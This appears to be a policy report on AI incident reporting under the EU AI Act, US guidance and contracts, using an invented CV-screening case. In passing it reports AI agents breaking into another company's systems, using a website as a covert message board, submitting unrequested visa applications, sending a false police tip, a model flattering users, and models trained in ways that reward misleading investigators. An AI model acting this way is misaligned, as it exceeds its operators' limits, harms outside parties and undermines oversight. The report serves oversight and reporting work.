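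The result in California isn't surprising, since most of the state's grounds for a report require death, injury or damage on an enormous scale. But if models can break into another company's systems without triggering a report, the threshold is too high to give much warning of worse incidents.

Experts disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the incident. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that this exemption probably puts the incident outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters reads Article 55 as applying only to developers of models already on the market.

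The first of two main replies is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models had attacked a real company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its controlled environment. The second is that at least one of the models was not experimental. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* identifies it as GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product available in Europe.

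If that is right, it is the best argument that OpenAI had to report, because an exemption for unreleased models can hardly cover one that customers are already using. The argument would not apply to an incident that involved only unreleased models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) likewise concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

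The Commission has not settled the matter. It told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty.

Even if the Act covered the models, the break-in had to be serious enough to report. It caused no known deaths, so the most likely ground for reporting it is serious harm to property, and it isn't obvious how that applies to a company's compromised computers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also describes the required severity as unclear. It reports that OpenAI did not formally report a separate case involving RubyGems, an online software registry, and suggests that the company may be interpreting its duty narrowly. OpenAI said its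 agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

In a third case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a message board. Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI had reported the case to the Commission, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that the company had not.

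In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. A report can therefore reach the right authority but leave out much of what that authority needs.

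### The White House's demand

The US government began to ask for reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that developers report incidents with their models immediately and fix any harm as fast as they can. Days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

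The day after that, three federal agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an outsider tricked the agent into the actions, the agencies do not treat the incident primarily as a control incident.

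This definition would cover the visa applications and probably the Hugging Face break-in. It would not cover the retailer's tool, which did what it was instructed to do, but badly. The practices are also voluntary, and the White House's demand did not create a general legal duty.

A requirement to report "immediately" also has little effect until the developer notices the problem. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, when a deadline that starts with awareness would not yet have started. The retailer could be similarly late if it checked its tool only once a year.

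### Whether to report near misses

The federal practices also include channels for developers to report near misses. GovAI wants to make these reports mandatory. It also recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the most serious ones.

The main argument for reporting near misses is that waiting for harm wastes information. An agent that tries to leave its test environment and is stopped only by the last barrier reveals nearly as much about the other barriers as one that gets out. Near misses should also be more common than disasters, so investigators can find patterns in them sooner. Hoefer similarly argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

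The main objection is that authorities would get more reports than they could handle. The EU unit that supervises the most advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web. If 30 developers each sent it five near misses a week, each member of staff would have about four to read. If each developer sent 100, each member of staff would have about 83, too many to read properly. The Commission was also concerned about trivial reports when it narrowed the definition of a serious incident for breaches of fundamental rights.

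Companies may also hesitate to describe their failures candidly if someone could use the description against them in court. GovAI suggests trying legal protection for developers that report early and honestly. Such protection would probably produce better reports, but it shouldn't cover a developer that reports the same failure every month without fixing it.

The EU's Code of Practice already contains a compromise. Hennis points out that the Act never mentions near misses, but the Code requires developers to consider them when identifying risks and reviewing safety measures. Developers could keep a full record of near misses, send the authority a short summary every quarter, and immediately report only cases in which a single safeguard prevented serious harm. With that threshold, mandatory reporting seems worth the extra work for developers of the most capable models.

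An employer's near misses are much more ordinary. A recruiter might open a low-scoring CV, find a nursing diploma that the summary left out, and invite the applicant to an interview anyway. The national authority would have little use for a separate report on each of these cases, but the software firm could use them to search for the same omission at its other customers. The employer could send the firm a monthly list with the model version, the kind of error and the number of applications checked. The firm needs that last figure to tell whether ten missing diplomas came from 100 CVs or 10,000.

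## Getting a report from the deployer to the model's developer

When the retailer in the screening example reports its missing diplomas, the report goes to the software firm that sold it the tool. The AI company that trained the model may never hear about the report. The AI Act does not appear to require the software firm to pass it on, so whether the firm does so depends on its contracts, its interests and how easy the AI company is to reach.

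### The route along the chain

Suppose the retailer emails the software firm's support address on 9 October to report 12 serious errors in 400 applications, up from 4. A busy support agent might close the ticket because the tool is running normally. A better one would pass it to the programmers, who would have to work out whether the firm's instructions or the model caused the errors.

They can run the affected CVs through the old and new versions of the model, once with the firm's usual instructions and once with a plain request to list every qualification. If the new version omits diplomas even after the plain request, the model is more likely to be the cause.

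The firm may still not tell the AI company. The firm can often work around a fault in the model by adding a line to the model's instructions, such as "always include foreign diplomas". That helps the retailer, and the firm can do it in an afternoon. But the fault remains in every other hiring tool that uses the model, and the AI company doesn't know about it.

Reports can also get lost at each step. Suppose recruiters report 30 per cent of the errors they notice to their manager, the retailer passes on half of those, and the software firm passes on a fifth of what it receives. The AI company would then learn of 3 in every 100 errors the recruiters noticed.

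Evidence can also be lost while a report is delayed. If the AI company deletes prompts and answers after 30 days, its record of a CV from 18 September will be gone on 18 October. If the software firm receives a report about that CV on 9 October and holds it for two weeks, the AI company will get it five days after the record was deleted.

The AI Act does little to prevent this. The reports that Articles 26 and 73 require go to the software firm and the authorities. Article 20, as passed in 2024, requires a provider that learns of a risk to investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it, but doesn't mention the model's supplier. The written agreement that Article 25 requires covers the help the AI company gives the firm, though the two could add a reporting clause.

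A report can still reach the AI company through the authorities. Under Article 75 of the 2024 text, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to get that information. The software firm can also complain to the AI Office under Article 89. An investigation could take months, though. A complaint has to allege an infringement of the Act, and a model's poor handling of foreign diplomas may not be one.

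### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to creating a direct route from deployer to developer. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what developers of models with systemic risk promise when they sign.

Under Commitment 9, these developers track, document and report serious incidents. They also promise to make reporting easier for integrators, users and other third parties by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". The software firm, the retailer and even an applicant should therefore be able to find out where to write, provided the developer has such a channel. But the promise covers only serious incidents, so it would not cover the retailer's suspicion on 9 October.

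The Code's measure on monitoring after release is broader. Developers must gather information about their model's capabilities and effects, and consider a list of methods that includes user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties and frequent conversations with affected groups. These methods are only examples, so a developer could choose to watch social media and work with universities without ever setting up a way for employers to send reports. The monitoring is also meant to assess systemic risks, and it is unclear whether missing diplomas in hiring tools would count as one.

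Once a developer learns that its model contributed to a serious incident, it must submit a first report by the deadline, describe the chain of events, and analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output. In the screening case, the retailer and the software firm may be the only ones that still have those inputs. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documentation for at least five years.

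Developers should collect information before anything serious happens because, as Samwald and colleagues point out, the relevant records may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a developer becomes aware of an incident. But the Code gives developers a reason not to look too hard for incidents, as the AI Act's rules do for the retailer, because a developer's deadline doesn't start if the report reaches only the software firm.

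The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow and Writer. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

A company on the list may not have promised to report incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that neither develop nor plan to develop a model with systemic risk can choose whether to sign the safety chapter. The Code also places no duties on a software firm that only builds on someone else's model.

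### Which channel to use

A deployer can try several channels to reach the model's developer. Nobody appears to have published comparable response times for them, so the speeds below are estimates based on how each channel works.

| Channel | Likely speed | Detail it can carry | Likely reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | Seconds to send, but rarely a reply | A rating and perhaps a sentence | Software that sorts feedback, then product staff |
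| Support ticket | Days | Free text and files | Support staff, who may know little about the model |
| Account manager | Hours or days | Anything the customer sends | A salesperson who can find the right engineer |
| Safety or security address | Days | Free text and files | Safety or security staff |
| Bug bounty | Days or weeks | Steps to reproduce the fault, with evidence | Security specialists, often at another company |
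| Flaw-report form | Days or weeks | Structured answers, from a few to several dozen | Whichever organisations receive the form |
| Regulator | Days in grave cases, otherwise months | Whatever the law requires, and more on request | Officials with legal powers |
| Public incident database | Weeks | A public summary | Researchers, journalists and other deployers |

If the software firm is large enough to have an account manager at the AI company, that is probably its best choice. The retailer has no account with the AI company, so it has no account manager or support desk there. A feedback button in the screening tool would normally send messages to the software firm.

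The retailer can then use only the channels for outsiders, most of which developers built for security researchers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. It found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or which one to use for a particular flaw, so a personnel manager probably would not know either.

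Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults, are a poor fit for the retailer because many concentrate on traditional security holes and exclude bias and unfairness. A bounty programme might well accept a report that an applicant had hidden text in a CV to make the tool award full marks, but it would probably reject one about missing diplomas.

The forms also differ in length. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form of MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53. Few people finish a long form, so a short one brings in more reports, but staff then have to write back for details that a long form would have collected. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

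A report to one developer seldom helps the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A deployer that sells versions of its tool built on two companies' models should test both versions and report to both developers.

Longpre and colleagues have built a tool to make reporting easier. The user fills in one form, with 6 required answers and up to 30 in all, and can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar service run by coordination centres, in which organisations subscribe to labels. Meta, for example, would receive every report labelled with one of its Llama models.

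These ideas would save work, but they depend on the reporter knowing which model the product uses, and the retailer may not know. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to handle flaws that spread along the supply chain. They also have no results yet on whether their form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

For now, the retailer should ask the software firm in writing to forward the report and to say when it did so. If a week passes without an answer, the retailer should write directly to the AI company's safety address. The retailer must still inform the authority whenever the law requires it.

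### What developers disclose about their channels

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. Seven indicators cover monitoring after release: a bug bounty, a process for disclosing flaws, a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, security incidents, misuse incidents, coordination with governments, and user feedback.

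The developers met 43 per cent of these on average. IBM met all seven, Writer six, AI21 Labs and OpenAI five, Amazon and Anthropic four, Google and Mistral three, and Meta two. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none.

To earn the point for feedback, a developer had to disclose a way to submit it and also summarise the main kinds it receives. A company with a feedback button in every chat window but no public summary would not earn it. The index measures disclosure, so even a high score does not show that anyone reads the messages. The scores also date from 2025, before the Code of Practice could have had much effect.

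The index suggests that a developer needs more than a reporting channel to learn what happens to its model once others deploy it. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers, both disclose that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what.

### Contract terms that keep a report moving

Since the law does not require the software firm to forward reports, the retailer should try to get that requirement into the contract before it buys the tool. The time limits below are suggestions.

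| Term | What the software firm promises |
|---|---|
| Named contacts | To name a person and a deputy who handle reports of faults |
| Acknowledgement | To have a person reply within two working days |
| Forwarding | To send suspected model faults to the model's developer within five working days, and tell the retailer when it has done so |
| Preserved records | To keep the prompts, answers and version numbers of the affected cases until both companies close the report |
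| Notice of changes | To give 30 days' notice of a new model version, or immediate notice of an emergency repair |
| Freedom to report | Not to use confidentiality clauses to stop the retailer from informing authorities or the model's developer |

The forwarding term matters most and is probably the easiest to forget, because a buyer naturally thinks about its own supplier. CVs are personal data, so the firm should promise to preserve records only for the affected cases, and should delete them once the investigation is over.

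The firm can keep some of these promises only if the developer cooperates. For example, it cannot give 30 days' notice of a change that it learns about on the day it happens. Wan and colleagues found that 6 of the 13 developers (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) did not disclose a protocol for numbering and retiring versions of their models, though some may inform customers privately. A small firm on a developer's standard terms has little chance of negotiating better ones, but it can store its own copies of the affected prompts and answers.

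No published study appears to have counted how many AI suppliers' contracts contain such terms. The large developers' public terms aren't encouraging. For example, OpenAI's conditions for security work require customers to report misuse of their access, but not faults in the model.

### What a useful report contains

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the location, since laws differ between countries. People can access the same model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, and a fault may come from any of these. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or collect the rest in an open text box.

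Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how quickly they must act. Only two of the forms include this question, Google's and the one from the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies deal with security flaws.

The retailer's report of 12 October could look like this. The whole case is invented, including the product details, the place and the test on fictitious CVs.

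| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | Since the September update, the tool more often leaves out qualifications of applicants who have worked abroad |
| Product and model | Screening tool, version 4.2. Model and version unknown; software firm to add |
| Access and place | Software firm's website, used in the Netherlands |
| Expected result | The summary includes every qualification relevant to the job |
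| Actual result | On the same 400 CVs, 12 serious errors with the new model version and 4 with the old. Nine occur only with the new version, one only with the old |
| How to reproduce it | Run the five attached fictitious CVs ten times through each version. The new one left out the diploma in 31 of 50 runs, the old one in 2 |
| Harm | Applicants may have lost interviews. Number not yet known |
| Certainty | Chance alone would produce so uneven a split of the ten errors about 2 per cent of the time. The software firm's instructions could still be the cause |
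| Action so far | Tool suspended and authority informed on 12 October |
| Publication | None so far. The software firm may forward this report without the retailer's name |
| Reply | To the named contact by Monday 16 October |

In the report, the retailer gives the number of CVs as well as the number of errors, and says what it does not know. Security researchers who tried early versions of Longpre and colleagues' form complained that some questions had no "unknown" option. Without that option, people who don't know an answer have to guess or give up.

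The fictitious CVs let the AI company see the fault without receiving an applicant's personal data. The retailer has to test them before sending them, because changing a name or a university can make the fault disappear, which would also be a clue to the cause.

A reporter should never attach certain evidence, such as sexual images of children that a model has produced. Even possessing these images may be a crime, and most of the reporting systems give no guidance on this. The reporter should contact the responsible authority without copying the images.

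### Why companies keep quiet

Longpre and colleagues conclude that people often don't report AI flaws, or send reports that lack critical information or never reach the right organisation. Their evidence comes mostly from researchers and from the organisations that receive reports. Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of employers why they keep quiet, but the retailer's possible reasons are easy to see.

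The retailer may worry that a rejected applicant's lawyer will find an email in which it admits that its tool overlooked 30 qualified people. It may also worry about bad press, or about a contract clause that forbids it to share test results. If its last report got no reply, the manager who spent three hours writing it will probably not write another.

The software firm may have even more to lose. If it tells the AI company that recruiters rejected people based only on faulty summaries, it also reveals that its customer broke a rule such as Anthropic's on human review, and the AI company could restrict the firm's account. A careful lawyer might well advise the firm to fix the problem without reporting it.

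One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who report in good faith. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter promise not to take legal or technical action against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases.

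The AI company's promise not to sue is valuable to a university laboratory that wants to test hiring models. It would do little for the retailer, which is mainly afraid of its own applicants and the regulator, because the AI company can't make that promise on behalf of a rejected applicant. The Code's wording doesn't clearly protect the software firm either, because the firm is a customer reporting a problem with its own product.

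A more useful promise for the firm would be that the developer will not suspend its account over a breach that the firm itself reports and promptly corrects. The developer could limit the promise to the first report of each problem and exclude deliberate misuse, so that a careless firm could not rely on it repeatedly. The developer would lose some power to punish, but it would learn about breaches it has almost no chance of detecting on its own.

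It would be unfair to applicants if governments went further and protected the retailer from their claims. Applicants would lose their compensation because the company that rejected them had reported the problem. It would be better to protect the act of reporting and still allow the facts to be used in court. Under the Code (Samwald and colleagues), a developer that reports a serious incident does not admit wrongdoing by doing so. A law could treat deployers' reports the same way and still let applicants obtain the test results and logs.

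Even this might not reassure a nervous company, since it usually fears the facts themselves. But silence is also risky, because a retailer that knew about the errors and kept using the tool would look much worse in court than one that reported them within days. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, authorities setting a fine should also consider whether the company reported its own infringement.

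Anonymous reporting helps protect a deployer's reputation, but the recipient can't ask an anonymous reporter for another ten CVs. The retailer can get most of the benefit by letting the software firm forward its report without the retailer's name. The easiest remedy is for recipients to reply to reports, which needs no new law. A developer that doesn't have anyone available to write a two-sentence reply is unlikely to have anyone investigating the fault.

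### Open models and agents with no vendor

Some deployers have no contract with the developer and no support desk to write to. Suppose an employee of the retailer builds an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own) from a downloaded model and a free email tool, and the agent sends rejections to 500 applicants whom nobody has assessed. The fault could lie in the original model, in changes someone else made to it before the employee downloaded it, in the email tool or in the employee's instructions.

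The retailer can write to the publisher of the model, to whoever modified the model and to the website that hosts it. The publisher may correct the next version, but other users of the same email tool would learn nothing from these letters.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting of such incidents. Because developers cannot easily observe incidents with models whose weights are public, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. They also criticise laws such as New York's RAISE Act that select models by the resources used to train them. They would consider a system's autonomy, tools and setting, because a small model with access to a company's email and bank account may be more dangerous than a large one that only answers questions.

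They point to how quickly such systems have spread. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it moves from one device to the next. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't measure how often such attacks happen, but it shows that a serious incident could occur without involving any developer's servers, in which case no developer's monitoring would detect it.

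An independent body could notice that 20 unrelated companies had trouble with the same email tool. It would also have less reason than a developer to blame the customer. Matias and Zhang add that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. An investigator should therefore trust the logs more than the agent's account of what it did.

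Getting people to report is difficult. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason not to, and propose cheaper reporting and strict rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that the results will be unreliable until there are standards for what counts as an AI incident and how to describe one. If one company reports every odd email and another reports only lawsuits, comparing the number of reports shows very little about whose agents are safer.

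An independent body also couldn't repair a downloaded model or switch off somebody else's agent. It could warn other users if they know which models and tools their agents contain. The retailer should therefore keep a list of them for every agent it runs.

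## How developers act on reports, and how a deployer checks the fix

Customers' reports lead developers to change their products, sometimes within days and sometimes only after weeks. In two well-documented cases from 2026, Anthropic and Microsoft fixed the software around the model without changing the model itself.

The deployer still has to check the repair. In the screening example, the retailer would need to test 299 new applications and find no serious errors to be 95 per cent confident that the repaired tool's rate of serious errors is below 1 per cent.

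### From the inbox to the cause

Suppose the software firm forwards the retailer's report about missing diplomas, and it reaches the AI company on Wednesday 18 October. A person at the AI company should acknowledge it and ask for any missing details, in this case the exact model version. The reply doesn't have to admit a fault. It is useful mainly because it lets the reporter know that they may not have caused the problem.

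LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse in the spring of 2026, users assumed they were doing something wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

Someone then has to triage the reports, sorting them by severity, credibility and likely cause to decide how soon to investigate each one. Suppose two other reports arrive on the same morning. A security researcher has found a phrase that makes the model help build a weapon, and a user complains that the model "has become stupid".

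The researcher's report should go first, because a single success could kill people and the phrase could spread within hours. The retailer's should come next, because although each missing diploma does less harm, the fault continues every day of the hiring season, and the report includes fictitious CVs that anyone can run. The AI company can do little with the third report alone, but should still count it, since a hundred such complaints after an update would be evidence of a fault.

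A developer that always investigates the most serious report first may never get to the retailer's. It could avoid this by reserving some of its investigators, perhaps one in five, for less serious faults that affect many people.

The investigators start by trying to reproduce the fault. In the retailer's test, the new version of the model left out the diploma in 31 of 50 runs and the old one in 2. If the AI company gets similar numbers, its engineers can study the fault, but the retailer may be right even if it doesn't. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither the company's tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made one of the bugs hard to reproduce, and one of those experiments hid the bug even when staff tested the public version. A developer should therefore copy the customer's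 set-up as exactly as it can before replying that it could not reproduce the problem.

The AI company also has to find out whether the model or the software firm's instructions caused the fault. It can repeat the firm's comparison of the two versions, using the fictitious CVs. The table shows made-up results.

| Runs out of 50 that left out the diploma | Software firm's instructions | Plain request to list every qualification |
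|---|---|---|
| Old version of the model | 2 | 1 |
| New version of the model | 31 | 3 |

Here the fault occurs only when the new version runs with the firm's instructions. The instructions limit the career summary to three lines, and the new version follows that limit more strictly than the old one did, so it drops the diploma to fit. The firm and the AI company could each blame the other's part in the fault, although either could fix it.

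Anthropic created a similar problem on its own. On 16 April 2026, it added an instruction to Claude Code that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. The software firm could use the same method on its own instructions.

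Once the AI company knows the cause, it should rate the severity again. A fault in one firm's instructions harms that firm's customers, but this one could affect any hiring tool that asks for short summaries.

### When ten customers see the same rise

Unlike the retailer, the AI company can look for the same fault elsewhere by running the fictitious CVs with other firms' typical instructions and by asking other customers for their figures.

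The retailer's rise from 4 to 12 errors in 400 applications was borderline on its own. Suppose ten customers each checked 400 applications before the update and 400 after it, and each found the same rise. Together they would have found 40 errors in 4,000 applications before and 120 in 4,000 after.

The error rates are still 1 and 3 per cent, so the difference is still 0.02. The overall error rate is 160 in 8,000, or 0.02. But the standard error falls from about 0.0099 to √(0.02 × 0.98 × (1/4,000 + 1/4,000)), or about 0.0031, so the difference is now 6.4 times the standard error instead of 2.02.

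If the update had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in six billion comparisons. Fisher's exact test also gives a probability below one in a billion. The pooled data suggest a rise of between 1.4 and 2.6 percentage points, a much narrower range than the retailer's own data gave.

This calculation assumes that all ten customers moved between the same two versions, counted the same things as serious errors, and checked similar applicants before and after the move.

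The pooled error rate can rise after an update simply because the mix of customers has changed. Suppose one customer has a steady error rate of 1 per cent and another 5 per cent. Before the update, the first supplies 3,000 applications and the second 1,000, so there are 80 errors in 4,000. Afterwards, the first supplies 1,000 and the second 3,000, so there are 160. The pooled rate doubles, although neither customer's rate has changed. To avoid this, the AI company should compare before and after within each customer and only then combine the results, for example with the Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard method for this.

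Customers who saw no rise in errors have no reason to write, so the reports an AI company receives can mislead it. Suppose the update had no effect on errors, and 300 customers each found 16 errors in total across two equal batches of applications, one from before the update and one from after. By chance alone, about 11 of them would find 12 or more of the 16 in the later batch. If only those 11 reported, the company would see an alarming rise in every report. It should therefore also ask for figures from customers who haven't complained.

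Even a real rise doesn't prove that the model is at fault. If all ten customers bought the same firm's tool, they also share its instructions, which could be the cause. A rise among ten customers with tools from different firms would be much better evidence against the model.

### Which fix to choose

A developer can respond in several ways, which differ in how quickly they work and whom they help. The speeds below are rough estimates.

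| Fix | Speed | Whom it helps | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Hours or days | Users of that one product | The new wording may push out something else |
| A filter or automatic check | Days or weeks | Everyone whose requests pass through it | It stops or flags some correct answers |
| Withdrawal of the version | Hours or days | Customers who use the developer's servers | The old version's faults return, and improvements disappear |
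| Retraining | Weeks or months | Everyone who moves to the new version | Unrelated behaviour may change, so customers have to test again |
| Restricted access | Hours or days | People whom the restricted use could harm | Careful customers lose the model too |
| Revised documentation | Days | Customers who read it | The fault remains |

To fix the missing diplomas, the software firm should first change its instructions so that the model includes every diploma, even if the summary runs over three lines. The AI company could use its documentation to warn other firms that same week.

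A filter could search each CV for words such as "degree" and "diploma" and flag any summary that leaves them out. It would catch many omissions, but it would also flag summaries that had sensibly left out an irrelevant qualification, such as a swimming diploma.

Ziosi and colleagues sort mitigations by whether they act on the data, the model, the system around the model or the wider ecosystem. New instructions and filters change only the system, so the model still tends to drop diplomas, and the fault can return as soon as someone at the software firm edits the instructions. Retraining, for example on short summaries that keep the diploma, might remove the tendency, but the model might then drop forklift licences instead.

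Withdrawing the new version is attractive when the rise is large and customers have already tested the old version, but less so if the new version also fixed a security flaw. For people who run downloaded weights, the developer can only publish a better version and a warning.

Banning the model from hiring tools would stop the harm quickly, but it would also shut out firms whose instructions never caused the fault. The AI company should use a ban only when it can't contain the fault another way. For most faults, a quick repair followed by a more lasting one is better than either alone.

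### Cases in which outside reports led to a change

In the best-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had released it because the formal tests and a trial with users looked good.

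User feedback therefore helped cause the fault as well as expose it. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer, and people often like flattery. Written complaints were more useful because they described what was wrong. OpenAI could act quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version.

The complaints about Claude Code in 2026 took longer to resolve, partly because three separate changes had overlapping effects.

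| Change to Claude Code | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model put less effort into each task by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| An instruction told the model to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. The bug passed several human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

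One of the most detailed complaints came from a business customer. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis that appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. Laurenzo found that Claude had begun reading less of the surrounding code before editing programs, and so needed more correction. The analysis drew on months of logs, and Laurenzo said the same prompt would reproduce the fault, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

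Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread part of the data. He said Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning from users but had not reduced it. He confirmed that the company had lowered the default effort, and said it had told users through a pop-up.

Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had got worse. This doesn't settle the whole dispute with Laurenzo, because Laurenzo dated the decline to February and the earliest of the three changes came on 4 March. Anthropic didn't mention AMD in its account, so it isn't clear how much this one analysis contributed. It did say that the repairs were possible because users had sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

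All three faults were in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic found that its API was unaffected, so a firm that had built its own tool on the API would not have seen the same decline.

Microsoft began one repair quickly but was slow to get it to every customer. Its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, summarised emails that customers had labelled confidential, even though they had set a rule to prevent this. A coding error let the assistant use messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The Stack found that Microsoft identified the error and began releasing a patch within three hours of logging the problem on 3 February 2026.

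Microsoft later dated the problem to 21 January. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) takes this as the day customers first reported it, while The Stack says it is unclear what the date means. Either way, the fault existed for at least 13 days before Microsoft logged it, and the company was still monitoring the patch's rollout on 19 February. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

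A simple test could have found this fault before customers did. Office365ITPros tested the repaired system by sending a confidential email about a made-up project and then asking Copilot about the project.

Both companies ran the product that customers complained about, so they could change it without asking anyone else. The AI company in the screening example could easily take longer to make a repair, because it would first have to get the report from the software firm and might then need the firm to change its instructions.

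### Warning other deployers

When one customer reports a fault, other customers may have it without knowing. Microsoft published an alert on 3 February about Copilot's failure to respect confidentiality labels, but described the problem as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". A security manager who read that might well have thought it meant poor summaries. According to The Stack, the alert went largely unnoticed until a news site reported the bug two weeks later.

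A useful warning includes the version, the dates, the effect and what the customer should do. The AI company could write that the new version may leave foreign diplomas out of short CV summaries, and that employers should reread the CVs of people they have rejected since the September update. Since the company doesn't know the retailers, it would send the warning to the software firms and ask them to pass it on.

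Public databases can reach deployers outside that chain. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on the Copilot bug, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026). The entry's machine-written summary refers to privacy breaches, although Microsoft says nobody saw anything they weren't allowed to see. A deployer can treat such an entry as a reason to run a test, but can't rely on it to judge how serious the fault was.

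Deciding when to send the warning is harder. An early warning may be wrong, and customers who receive many false alarms stop reading warnings. If the fault is a security hole, the warning may also help attackers before a repair exists. Neither concern justifies delaying a warning about missing diplomas once the AI company has reproduced the fault, because nobody can exploit the information and every week of waiting adds rejections that employers will have to reopen.

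### Whether reports reach formal risk assessments

A developer can fix a fault without reconsidering how risky its model is. The large developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess the most serious risks, so these frameworks should show whether the developers use what they learn after release.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, two of which concern new risks that appear after release. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 10 per cent if it only mentioned it, 50 per cent if it described it in moderate detail but with important gaps, and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. Different members of the team did the initial scoring and the review.

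| Company | Looks for new risks after release | Feeds them back into its risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 75% |
| Cohere | 50% | 0% |
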